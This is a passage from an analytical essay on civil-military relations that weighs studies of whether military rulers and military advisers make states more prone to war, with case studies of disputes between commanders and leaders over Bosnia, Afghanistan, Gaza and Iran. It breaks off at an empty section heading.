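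However, controlling for rivalry may remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. One of Kim's two measures counts states as rivals if they have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. A junta that keeps provoking its neighbor would create the rivalry that later seems to explain its behavior.

Suppose juntas and party-based dictatorships start out equally safe, but juntas provoke their neighbors so often that they have a rival in 40 of 100 years, compared with 10 of 100 for party-based dictatorships. If both start a dispute in 30 percent of years with a rival and 5 percent of other years, the juntas start 15 disputes and the party-based dictatorships 7.5. Comparing only the years with a rival would show no difference, even though military rule had doubled the number of disputes.

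Kim's other measure, which depends on whether leaders saw another state as a threatening enemy, is less vulnerable to this problem. The finding that juntas tend to emerge after a territorial rivalry begins also supports Kim's order of events. Military rule could still make an existing rivalry worse.

Scholars also disagree about whether outside threats bring soldiers to power. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Michael Desch argues that threats from abroad make it easier for civilians to control their armies. If he is right, soldiers would tend to govern safer countries, and a simple comparison like Sechser's would understate how much military rule contributes to conflict.

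White's (2016) distinction between long-standing threats and sudden crises offers a way to reconcile these views. In *Crises and Crisis Generations*, he argues that major international crises make armies more professional and less political, both immediately and in the long run. A border dispute that lasts for decades might therefore strengthen the army's hold on politics until a serious crisis weakens it.

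Having fewer officers in the cabinet did not keep Egypt from going to war while its territorial dispute with Israel remained. Officers dominated the cabinet until Egypt lost the 1967 war against Israel. *Conflict, Generations, and Long-term Change in Civil-Military Relations* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017) reports that by 1973 civilians held most cabinet posts and officers were largely confined to defense, a change that many senior officers accepted. Yet Egypt started a war that year, under President Anwar Sadat, a former officer, to recover land it had lost in 1967.

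### Who started the wars of 1946 to 2007?

Most militarized disputes never become wars, so a government that often makes threats may not often start wars. In *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, Mukhametov (2026) examined 38 interstate wars from 1946 to 2007, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and classified the governments that started them.

The answer depends on what counts as military rule. Under one classification, a dictatorship is military if its leader was an officer before taking power. By this standard, military dictators started 26 percent of the wars and civilian dictators 36 percent. Another classification is based on who controls policy and the choice of leaders. By that standard, military regimes started 16 percent of the wars, one-man dictatorships 18 percent and party-based dictatorships 29 percent. Mukhametov concludes that military rule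 is not the most warlike form of autocracy.

These percentages cannot support that conclusion without figures for how common each kind of government was. If military dictators had ruled 15 percent of states and civilian dictators 40 percent, the military dictators would have been almost twice as likely to start a war, even though they started fewer. The numbers are also very small. Of 38 wars, 16 percent is about six and 18 percent is about seven.

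Mukhametov also concludes that juntas start fewer wars than individual military dictators, because the officers in a junta can block one another's decisions. He counts only one junta that started a war, Argentina's in 1982. But juntas usually last only three to five years, so they have had fewer opportunities to start one. With so few wars, the result also depends heavily on how he classified each government. For example, he removed El Salvador, which attacked Honduras in 1969, because its president had won an election as the candidate of a dominant party.

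Every war that Mukhametov attributes to military rule involved a territorial dispute. This fits Kim's explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if wars that civilian governments started were less often about territory. It would also help to know how many military governments had territorial disputes but stayed at peace.

Military rule might discourage foreign wars. Mukhametov cites Stanislav Andreski's argument that an army busy repressing opponents at home becomes less capable of fighting abroad. Even without civilians to restrain them, then, officers who govern may avoid war because they need their soldiers at home.

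### If oversight creates the caution

In Feaver's theory, officers already have preferences about a war, and monitoring and punishment determine whether they act on those preferences. Sechser's explanation implies that civilian oversight may also change which wars officers want.

The officers in the earlier example subtracted 40 from the value of any war that failed. Suppose 25 of those points came from the punishment they expected from civilians, and the other 15 from the deaths of their soldiers and the damage to the army. If civilians could no longer punish them, the officers would subtract only 15.

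| Choice | Officers whom civilians can punish | Officers whom civilians cannot punish |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Small force | −21 | −3.5 |
| Large force | −1 | 4 |

Without civilian control, the same officers would be less reluctant to start a war and would recommend one, but they would still prefer to fight it with a large force.

This result depends on civilians punishing officers for failure, whereas in Feaver's theory they punish officers for shirking. If a president punished only disobedience, officers would carry out the chosen plan, whether it was cautious or reckless. A president who fired generals after every defeat would make them wary of risky wars, but would also give them a reason to shirk by exaggerating the number of troops a war would need.

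Fear of punishment cannot be the only source of American officers' caution. Officers surveyed in 1998 and 1999 were lukewarm about humanitarian missions, even though the missions were hypothetical and no civilian would punish them for the outcome. Civilian oversight could also instill caution gradually, if civilians promote cautious officers who then train the next generation. That caution might survive for years after civilians lost control.

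The best test would follow the same army before and after a change in civilian control. Kim's comparisons that allow for lasting differences between pairs of states come closest, and they count against the idea that military rule makes a country more warlike. But they compare military rulers with civilian dictators, who may have little control over their armies. They cannot show what would happen if officers who had spent their careers under firm civilian control no longer had to fear it.

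An American president has to decide how much to protect generals from the consequences of failure. More protection could lead them to give more honest estimates, because they would have less reason to exaggerate the dangers of a war. But if Sechser is right, it could also make them more willing to recommend war.

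## How much does advice change what leaders decide?

Officers' caution or eagerness affects decisions to use force only if leaders act on their advice. Presidents can ignore advice or hire advisers who already agree with them. For a long time, researchers had detailed data on leaders' backgrounds but little on their advisers, so they could not tell how often advice changed leaders' decisions.

### Hawks and doves in the president's meetings

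Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub collected the records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which American presidents discussed foreign policy. About 29 percent were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal sessions, some with only one adviser. The records contain more than 100,000 remarks by 1,134 people.

The researchers could not survey these people, so they estimated each person's hawkishness from biography. They used surveys of Cold War foreign policy elites to train a statistical model that predicts hawkishness from party, age, sex, education, and military, combat and diplomatic experience, then applied it to everyone in the meetings. The scores are crude, because two people with the same background get much the same score even if their beliefs differed. But the scores do not depend on what anyone said in the meetings, which avoids the circularity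 of classifying advisers as hawks because they gave hawkish advice.

In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks asked someone else for information or an opinion, and people disagreed openly in 64 percent of the meetings. Advisers' recommendations tended to match their hawkishness scores. Those at the 80th percentile were 72 percent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict.

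The meetings produced 950 decisions about American adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, meaning anything from a threat to the use of force. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the most dovish, when each adviser was weighted by how much they spoke. The president's own hawkishness was not systematically related to the decisions.

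That comparison is between the two extremes in the data, and no president replaces a whole group of doves with a whole group of hawks. A single adviser has a modest influence, although the advisers together have a large one. In the kind of model the researchers used, equal steps in hawkishness multiply the expected number of conflictual decisions by the same factor. If moving across the whole range triples the number, moving an eighth of the way raises it by about 15 percent. This is roughly the effect of replacing a strong dove who does an eighth of the talking with a strong hawk who talks as much. The meetings produced about one conflictual decision for every four sessions, so the new adviser would add about one more in every 26 sessions.

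### Did presidents choose advisers who agreed with them?

Most presidents had both hawks and doves among their advisers. If hawkish presidents had hired only hawks, the advisers' scores would just reflect what the president wanted. Jost and colleagues report that hawkishness varied 5.6 to 27 times as much within administrations as between them, but those figures seem to compare the total variation with the variation between administrations. By their own statistics, differences between administrations made up 3.7 to 17.9 percent of the total, which would make the variation within administrations about 4.6 to 26 times as large. The variety among advisers is large by either calculation, and it is one reason it matters whether AI advisers would offer the same variety.

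A president with a mixed team can still decide whom to invite. Lyndon Johnson kept Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of meetings on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. To account for this, the researchers compared meetings under the same president and controlled for the topics discussed. They also repeated the analysis without the meetings, comparing the hawkishness of the National Security Council's senior members with American involvement in militarized disputes each month. Hawkish advisers were still associated with more conflict.

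This evidence is weaker than what randomly assigning advisers would provide. If the Soviet Union makes a threatening move, hawks may speak up more, and the president may want to respond firmly whatever they say. Hawkish talk and conflictual decisions would then rise together even if the advice changed nothing. The researchers controlled for the number of disputes that had challenged the United States over the previous five years, but that is a poor measure of threats in the week before a decision.

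The evidence that advisers mattered is stronger than the evidence that presidents' own views did not. The data cover only eight presidents, so one unusual president could hide a real relationship.

Presidents who know a subject well might be harder to sway. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argued in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that the balance of experience between presidents and their advisers affects decisions in war. Jost and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that hawkish advisers had as much influence under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. They do not expect the same influence in dictatorships where disagreeing with the leader is dangerous. Former members of Saddam Hussein's government said nobody dared challenge his view of events before the 2003 war.

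Even in a democracy, a group of advisers does not automatically correct a leader's mistakes. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that make people more hawkish, such as thinking less of a peace offer because the enemy proposed it, or taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did, whether or not the group had a leader, and diverse groups did no better. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making". The experiments tested only particular biases, so an adviser might still prevent a mistake by telling the leader something the leader does not know.

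### Soldiers talk about armies and diplomats talk about politics

Advisers can also affect a decision through the subjects they discuss. Schub studied 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower administration through the Carter administration, when the president and his advisers considered using force. A president in that position needs to know about both the enemy's forces and its politics, including how united the country is, how much punishment its leaders will accept, and whether a military victory would produce the political result he wants.

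Political questions are usually harder to answer. Aerial photographs can show where an enemy has put its missiles, but not how long its government will keep fighting. American troops had been fighting in Vietnam for seven years when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expressed surprise at how many casualties the North could absorb.

Schub used a computer to sort the advice into military and political content and to count words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "approximately". The Joint Chiefs and the civilians in the Defense Department spoke mainly about military matters, while State Department officials spoke more about politics. They also used about 18 percent more of these uncertain words than the defense and military advisers did. The difference was 38 percent when each side kept to its own specialty.

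In 1965, President Johnson was considering intervention in the Dominican Republic. Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the country, but a State Department official warned that the "loyalties of the troops outside the capital are still uncertain".

A president who hears mainly from the military could therefore become overconfident even if no officer wants a war. Suppose an invasion has a 90 percent chance of defeating the enemy's army and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of producing an acceptable government. The chance of achieving both is 45 percent. If the president values success at 100 and puts the war's losses at 65, the invasion is worth −20. But if the advisers discuss only the battle, the president may treat the chance of success as 90 percent and value the invasion at 25. Something similar may have happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.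 George W. Bush sidelined the State Department, and he later found the country much harder to govern than he had expected.

Schub did not test whether presidents noticed the difference in certainty, which was small in absolute terms. Words of uncertainty made up 5.6 percent of the State Department's advice and 5.0 percent of everyone else's. Advisers who use more of these words are not necessarily better at judging the odds.

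Diplomats were not consistently more dovish than civilian defense officials. An old rule in the study of bureaucracies, "where you stand depends on where you sit", implies that defense officials should favor force and diplomats should favor talks. Schub compared the civilians at the two departments and found no substantive difference in nearly half of the crises. Defense officials were more aggressive in 30 percent and diplomats in 25 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

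He left uniformed officers out of this comparison because they may want a larger role for the military but also be more sensitive to losses in war. His result therefore cannot show whether the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was more hawkish than the secretary of state.

### Why hawkish chairmen can advise caution

Jost and colleagues compared those two positions, and chairmen generally scored as more hawkish. But Betts found that officers were seldom the most eager to intervene in Cold War crises.

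The two findings measure different things. A hawkishness score predicts how someone with the chairman's background would answer general questions about force. It indicates which way he is likely to lean over many decisions, but not reliably what he will recommend in any one of them. If a dovish adviser recommended conflict in 10 of every 100 meetings, an adviser who was 72 percent more likely to do so would still recommend it in only about 17.

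Most actions a president takes against an adversary also fall well short of war. An officer can support a blunt warning to Moscow, more arms tests and an extra aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean, and still oppose landing troops in a country with no clear enemy. In the data on meetings, the warning and the landing would each count as one conflictual decision.

Karlin and Burrows, *Elizabeth Saunders' "The Insiders' Game"* (2026), contains two reviews of Saunders's book on how insiders influence decisions about war. In one, the former Pentagon official Mara Karlin describes the example of Lebanon, where President Reagan sent marines in 1982 for what his officials thought would be a few weeks. Some advisers at the State Department, the CIA and the White House wanted American forces to support the Lebanese government directly in its civil war. The Defense Department wanted to limit the American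 role to training, equipping and advising the Lebanese army.

Jost and colleagues cite Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, a hawk by most standards, as a like-minded adviser chosen by a hawkish president, Ronald Reagan. But Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, resisted a larger American role in Lebanon. After a bombing killed 241 American military personnel in Beirut in 1983, Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Reagan's order to expand the rules for using force in response. Reagan withdrew the marines early the next year. Karlin thinks the military's caution helped the United States limit its losses, although the Lebanese army fell apart after the marines left.

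A president who replaced a hawkish chairman with a dovish one should therefore expect less support for threatening a major rival. But the new chairman might be no more cautious about a mission like the one in Lebanon, which hawks also opposed.

### Political cover

Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs could influence Reagan without persuading him that the mission was a mistake. He had to accommodate them partly because an open quarrel could have brought scrutiny from Congress. Advisers have this kind of influence because they can make a decision easier or harder to defend in public.

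In Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a discussion of her book, Saunders explains how insiders influence presidents. Voters can punish a president only at elections, but presidents deal constantly with officers, legislators and senior civilian officials, who have their own information, ambitions and policy preferences. These insiders can help or hurt a president long before the next election, and they are few enough for the president to bargain with individually.

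Suppose a president is deciding how many more troops to send to a war. On the merits alone, the president values sending none at 20, a moderate number at 12 and all that the generals want at 5. The generals would criticize a refusal strongly and a compromise mildly.

| Choice | Value on the merits | Cost of the generals' opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send none | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Send a moderate number | 12 | 2 | 10 |
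| Send all they want | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The president chooses the compromise without changing his or her mind about the war. If the generals' opposition did half as much damage, sending none would be worth 12.5 and the compromise 11, so the president would send none. In this example, officers' influence depends on how much damage their disagreement can do.

Military pressure restrained Reagan in Lebanon but pushed Barack Obama toward escalation in Afghanistan. In 2009 Obama agreed to send 30,000 more troops, more than he favored, and at the same time announced when they would start to leave. He also made his senior advisers read the strategy and agree to it, so that none could easily disown it later.

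Saunders thinks that this kind of bargaining makes American decisions more hawkish overall, even if most insiders are not eager for war. Democratic presidents fear looking weak and often appoint Republican defense secretaries, whom they then have to listen to. A Democrat who wants to stay out of a war would gain most from a well-known hawk's support, but would have to concede a lot to get it. A hawkish president can win over doves with smaller concessions, such as asking Congress or the United Nations to authorize the war.

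A single endorsement can be valuable if the public respects the person who gives it. In 2002, as secretary of state, Colin Powell tried to raise concerns about invading Iraq. In January 2003 Bush asked for his support and got it. Powell was a civilian by then, but he had become popular as a general.

The former CIA analyst Mathew Burrows questions why, on Saunders's account, Obama needed to satisfy the military when his party had large majorities in Congress in 2009. Saunders answers that Obama wanted to keep his team together, especially Defense Secretary Robert Gates, whom he had kept on from the Bush administration. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can usually find some insider whom a president wanted to please.

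Burrows also points to the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy, a Democrat, rejected the advice of generals who wanted to bomb. Kennedy had been reading Barbara Tuchman's history of the start of the First World War and worried that generals tend to offer a single inflexible plan. He also decided before telling congressional leaders, and kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Secrecy probably helped him overrule the generals, because they had little chance to rally opposition while he was deciding. If so, officers have more of this kind of influence over long wars and public debates than over a two-week crisis.

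*Principals with Agency* (2022) gives other evidence that leaders listen to officers partly for political reasons. Its case studies show that civilians gave more weight to military expertise than to other expertise even when they had other sources. The article argues that they did so because opposing military advice is politically hard and agreeing with it often benefits them. The cases rule out a lack of alternatives as the reason, but not the possibility that civilians thought the officers knew more.

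### Would the public side with the generals?

Officers can give leaders political cover only if the public cares what officers think. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) tested this using survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. They told some participants what senior military leaders thought about a policy, then asked participants for their own views. The officers' views changed people's answers, and their opposition had more effect than their support. In an earlier report, *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) warned that such effects give politicians a reason to seek generals' endorsements, which could politicize the military.

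*No Right to Be Wrong* (Krebs, Ralston and Rapport, 2021) reports a June 2019 survey of 1,921 Americans about what a president should do when he disagrees with senior officers. Nearly 40 percent said he should approve a mission the officers support even if he thinks it is not worthwhile, and just over half said he should reject a mission they oppose even if he thinks it is worthwhile.

Both studies suggest that officers have more power to discourage a new war than to build support for one. Once a war has begun, the same power may favor escalation, because officers can then object to a withdrawal or to a force they consider too small.

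People's answers also depended on who was president. In 2019, under Donald Trump, 58 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners wanted the president to give way to officers who opposed a mission, compared with 40 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners. In 2013, under Barack Obama, other researchers had asked whether a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice.

| Share who said the president should basically follow the generals | 2013, under Obama | 2019, under Trump |
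|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 34 percent | 11 percent |
| Democrats | 9 percent | 28 percent |

Many people apparently wanted generals to restrain a president they disliked, regardless of their opinion of the military. A general's objection may therefore appeal most to people who already oppose the president. It would hurt the president more if it convinced the president's supporters, but they were the least inclined to defer to officers.

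However, partisanship cannot fully explain why support for civilian control fell between 1998-99 and 2021. Krebs and Ralston found that it fell in both parties, although a Democrat was president both times. In the late 1990s, about 30 percent of each party strongly agreed that civilians should have the final say on using force. By 2021, 24 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans did.

In the 1998-99 survey, 44 percent of civilians thought high-ranking officers should have the final say, but only 8 percent of officers agreed. A president may therefore have more to fear from how the public reacts to a disagreement with the generals than from the generals wanting to make the decision themselves.

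### Officers who pay attention to the polls

Leaders may seek officers' support to win over the public, but public opinion also affects what officers advise. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) reports a survey experiment in which American military officers were less likely to recommend using force when the public opposed it.

Officers do not run for office, but Lin-Greenberg suggests that those who consider public opinion when giving advice may be protecting their institution, or may think that advice in a democracy should take account of what people want. Officers may also treat polls as evidence about the chance of success if they share the post-Vietnam worry that public support will run out before a war is won.

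Polls give voters some influence over military advice, but this can mislead a president who thinks the advice is purely technical. If a war polls badly and the generals are reluctant to fight it, the president may count these as two separate reasons to stay out, even though the generals are reluctant partly because they have seen the same polls.

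## What happened when commanders disagreed with leaders over Bosnia, Afghanistan, Gaza and Iran?

Averages over hundreds of meetings show that advisers matter, but not how a general who disagrees with a leader tries to change the decision. The disputes over Bosnia, Afghanistan, Gaza and Iran provide that detail. Memoirs and histories cover Bosnia and Afghanistan well. For Gaza and Iran, the public has learned about generals' private advice mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many of these officials had a stake in the argument, and disagreement is more newsworthy than agreement, so the reports probably make officers look more opposed to their leaders than they usually are.

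### Bosnia, 1992–95

President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep American troops out of the war that broke out in Bosnia in 1992. Bill Clinton, who succeeded him in January 1993, wanted to protect Bosnian civilians from Serb attacks but did not want a ground war. Senior officers warned that limited air strikes might not stop the fighting and could draw the United States into a much larger war. In August 1992 Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, an assistant to Joint Chiefs chairman Colin Powell, told a Senate committee that ending the war might take about 400,000 troops. Powell argued against a limited intervention in a newspaper article that October.

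The best-known clash came at a White House meeting early in Clinton's presidency. Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the United Nations, asked Powell what the point of having such a superb military was if the country could not use it. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he thought he would have an aneurysm. He told her that the military would carry out any mission, but civilians had to set the political goal first.

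Clinton did not start a sustained bombing campaign until August 1995, after Powell had retired and Bosnian Serb forces had murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. NATO aircraft then bombed the Bosnian Serbs for about two weeks while Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced on the ground. The warring parties reached a peace agreement in November, and NATO sent about 60,000 troops, a third of them American, to enforce it.

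Enforcing an agreement that all sides have signed takes fewer troops than ending a war, so the gap between McCaffrey's figure and 60,000 doesn't show that his was inflated. His testimony was advice unless he privately believed that a smaller force would be enough, and there is no good evidence that he did. Powell's article is closer to shirking, because he took his argument to the public. But Bush largely agreed with him at the time, so the article put more pressure on the next president than on Bush.

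Officers were slower than many civilians to recommend force in Bosnia, as the usual claim predicts. They later wanted a large peacekeeping force but were not eager to widen the bombing. Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, wanted the bombing to continue in September 1995, but he recalled officers saying they would run out of approved targets within days.

### Afghanistan, 2009

President Obama wanted to weaken al-Qaeda without committing the United States to an open-ended war. He had already sent about 21,000 more troops to Afghanistan when General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, asked for another 40,000. In a confidential assessment, McChrystal warned that if the United States did not regain the initiative within about a year, it might no longer be able to defeat the insurgency. The Washington Post obtained a leaked copy and published it in September 2009, while Obama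 was still deciding. Soon afterward, McChrystal publicly rejected a narrower strategy, like the one Vice President Joe Biden favored, when an audience in London asked him about it.

Obama wanted a real choice, but the military gave him options of about 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 troops. Few people thought that 10,000 would be enough or that the country could spare 85,000, which left the 40,000 McChrystal had requested. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General James Cartwright, had worked out a 20,000-troop option, and that the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, tried to keep it from the White House. Obama settled on 30,000.

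The request for 40,000 troops was advice, but trying to keep an option from the president was shirking, if Woodward is right. The leak was also shirking if an officer was responsible, though the leaker has never been publicly identified. Obama punished nobody for either. He removed McChrystal the following June, after *Rolling Stone* quoted the general's aides mocking civilian officials.

The Afghan review is a good example of officers wanting more force once a war has begun. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton also supported a large increase, so the dispute was not simply between officers and civilians. The review is not evidence of whether officers are slow to start wars, because the United States had already been fighting in Afghanistan for eight years.

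### Gaza City, 2025

In August 2025, 22 months into Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he intended to take control of the whole territory. The military's chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, reportedly told ministers that this would endanger the hostages Hamas still held and exhaust the army. He preferred to surround Gaza City rather than occupy it. Israeli reporters learned of his objections mostly from anonymous officials, but Zamir also said publicly that he would keep stating his views without fear.

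The security cabinet approved capturing Gaza City, which was less than Netanyahu had announced but more than Zamir wanted. Zamir's forces began the ground assault in September, and a ceasefire followed in October.

Zamir argued before the decision and carried it out afterward, so he was working rather than shirking. The leaks do not change this, because his opponents in the cabinet also had a reason to publicize the quarrel.

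Zamir's objections are direct evidence against the claim that officers favor escalation once a war has begun. He was not a dove, and he had directed a major offensive in Gaza that spring. Roger Hilsman, whom Basha i Novosejt and McNulty quote, complained in 1962 that officers beat their chests until it was time to fight and then started backing down, which is the reverse of the usual claim. A more sympathetic explanation is that Zamir expected further fighting to achieve less and bring greater losses than it had in the spring.

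### Caine's warnings about Iran

Early in 2026 President Trump threatened to attack Iran if it did not accept a new nuclear agreement. *Balancing act*, by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky, reports that he pushed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for weeks to draw up plans ranging from strikes on missile and nuclear sites to killing Iran's leaders. The report relies on ten current and former officials, nearly all unnamed, who said Caine raised concerns inside the Pentagon about the scale and complexity of a major operation and about American casualties. At a White House meeting in February, Caine could not predict what would happen if the United States overthrew Iran's government.

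*Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) summarizes similar anonymous accounts from other newspapers, in which Caine also worried about munitions shortages and a lack of support from allies.

But Caine did not tell Trump to stay out of the war. A source in Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (2026) said Caine was not advocating a strike but would carry out whatever Trump decided. He may also have been milder with the president than with other officers. One person familiar with their conversations told Bertrand and colleagues that he was "definitely pulling punches", which his spokesman denied. Others said he wanted to keep his influence by avoiding the open clashes that General Mark Milley, one of his predecessors, had with Trump.

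Trump responded to the reports on February 23, writing that it was "100 percent incorrect" that Caine opposed going to war and that Caine thought the war would be "something easily won". Boot points out in *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military's Warning on Iran Seriously* that none of the reports had said Caine opposed an attack. The claim about an easy victory is much harder to reconcile with them. Caine's spokesman said only that the chairman gives his advice confidentially and does not advocate a single course of action. When a chairman keeps his advice private, the president is free to describe it himself, and can even claim the military's support for a war its top officer has doubts about.

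Boot thought that so many similar stories within a few days looked "very much like a concerted messaging campaign" by the military. Caine's private warnings were advice, but if officers leaked them to make an attack politically harder, the leaks were shirking. Civilians could also have been the sources. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Joint Chiefs Chairman Warns Trump of Significant Risks if US Attacks Iran* that Vice President JD Vance was also raising questions about the risks, and that Trump's negotiators, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, wanted more time for talks.

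Trump decided to attack, and American and Israeli forces started bombing Iran on February 28. According to an account quoted in Raw Story's *Trump blanked clear warnings from military brass in rush to war*, Caine had told Trump that a major campaign would drastically deplete American weapons and that he saw no clear way to replace them quickly. Raw Story attributes Trump's decision largely to an hour-long presentation by Netanyahu. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also argued for war and told Trump it would be quick and fairly easy, according to several officials cited in *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon's spokesman called such accounts of Hegseth's position fictional.

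If these accounts are accurate, Caine was slower to favor war than the president and the defense secretary, which fits the usual claim. But he seems to have been no more cautious than Vance, and the civilians disagreed with one another at least as much as they did with him.

### Why Caine backed the raid on Venezuela

Caine had been much more willing to use force against Venezuela less than two months earlier. On January 3 American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him out of the country. Two sources told Axios that Caine was "all-in" on that operation but more cautious about Iran because he saw a greater risk of entanglement and American casualties there.

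A general dislike of using force would have made Caine reluctant in both cases. If he had wanted to save force for dangerous enemies, as surveys from the 1990s suggest officers do, he would have been more reluctant about Venezuela than about Iran. The two operations differed most in how they might end. The raid, which Boot describes as "one and done", had a definite objective and was over in hours. In Iran, Trump had not defined victory, and the enemy could keep fighting after the first attack. An officer with much to lose from a failed operation would support the raid and hesitate over the war, even if his attitude to force was the same in both cases.

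However, Axios' sources spoke after the raid had succeeded, when they were more likely to remember Caine as enthusiastic about it. Caine also did not speak for every officer. In late 2025 Hegseth forced out Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded American forces in Latin America, because he thought Holsey was too slow to act against suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean. Sources told Bertrand and colleagues that Holsey's command worried the operations were unlawful. If that is why Holsey held back, his case is as hard to classify as the case of the military lawyers who opposed the special commissions.

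### Stop bombing or return to full-scale war

The first phase of the Iran war ended with a ceasefire on April 7. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, but Iran could still threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June the two governments announced a framework for ending the war and reopening the strait. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026), in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, called it the biggest breakthrough so far, but the framework collapsed within weeks. In July American aircraft bombed targets around the strait for two weeks, and Trump was leaning toward a return to major combat.

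Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East, recommended halting the bombing around the Strait of Hormuz. According to two anonymous sources cited in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*, he argued that the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that his forces had hit most of their chosen targets. He saw no point in continuing unless Trump wanted to resume major combat and strike the 20 percent of designated targets that remained from the first phase. If the 13,000 targets already struck were the other 80 percent, that would mean striking more than 3,000 others.

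Trump paused the strikes on July 24. Unnamed sources told Axios that Cooper's recommendation and advice from others had influenced him. KOAA's *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026), which also cites unnamed sources, reports that Caine and Vance both raised concerns about escalation at a White House meeting that day.

Cooper's reasoning resembles the all-or-nothing advice that officers gave after Korea and Vietnam. But by these accounts he described a return to major combat as an option without recommending it, so his reasoning does not show that he wanted to escalate. He was advising rather than shirking, because he gave his views to the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the White House before the decision, and the Axios story appeared only after Trump had paused the strikes.

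Bertrand and colleagues report that Caine had earlier doubted the value of an expensive operation that Hegseth championed in 2025 against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. Sources said that Caine eventually recommended that Trump wind it down, and Trump announced a ceasefire shortly afterward.

### The split over a larger strike

Some officers in Central Command (CENTCOM) apparently did want to escalate. Ynetnews' *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* relays a CNN report about a much larger operation that Trump seemed ready to approve in late July. One anonymous source said the only people in favor of it were "elements of CENTCOM", though Israel broadly supported escalation. The source did not say whether Cooper was among them. Betts found a similar division between field commanders and Washington during the Cold War.

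Caine was wary of the operation. Sources told CNN that he was looking for an "off-ramp" because he thought air power alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals. His spokesman rejected anonymous descriptions of his private conversations, but Caine had told Congress publicly in July that "airpower has its limits".

Officers can disagree in this way even if they want the same things. The officers in the earlier example value success at 40, subtract 40 for failure, and subtract 25 for using a large force. If p is the chance that a large campaign succeeds, they score it at

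40p − 40(1 − p) − 25 = 80p − 65

Suppose stopping counts as a failure and scores −40. Officers then prefer the large campaign if its chance of success is above about 31 percent, so a field commander who puts the chance at 40 percent will favor it and a chairman who puts it at 20 percent will not. If an agreement to reopen the strait let the president claim a partial victory, stopping might score only −10. Officers would then prefer the campaign only if its chance of success were at least 69 percent, and the field commander would also prefer to stop. This may be why Caine and other officials were reportedly looking for an exit that would give Trump at least a "symbolic" victory.

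Caine pressed his case partly through other advisers. CNN's sources said he talked to Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and CIA Director John Ratcliffe about the risks of escalation, and tried to coordinate positions with senior officials before they met Trump. This reduced the variety of advice Trump heard, but it was not shirking if the officials believed what they told him.

In conversations with Trump, Caine reportedly warned about the risks and the depleted stockpiles, but also said of the Iranians, "We could absolutely wreck them." According to CNN, he was more direct with others about his belief that bombing would not achieve Trump's goals. Both statements could be true, and a president would want to hear both equally clearly. An officer who softens an unwelcome estimate to keep his access to the president is following his own preferences, as is one who exaggerates the dangers.

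Trump did not carry out the larger strike, but it is unclear how much Caine influenced that decision. CNN reported that Trump backed away after Middle Eastern allies warned that Iran could retaliate against their energy facilities. In August Trump said he had ordered "the biggest attack since World War II", which may have been the same plan, and then called it off because of claims of new negotiations. A source told the Washington Post that Trump held back from massive strikes partly because of shortages of long-range missiles and air-defense interceptors. American forces had fired more than 850 Tomahawk missiles and 1,000 interceptors in the first month of the war. Such shortages would have limited Trump's options even if no officer had advised caution.

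Trump may not have understood how severe the munitions problem was. Two people told the Post that he confronted Hegseth at Camp David about apparently having been misled, and said he thought the problem "had been fixed". The White House said this never happened. If it did, Trump had either discounted Caine's prewar warning or believed a later assurance that the problem was under control.

### The August objections

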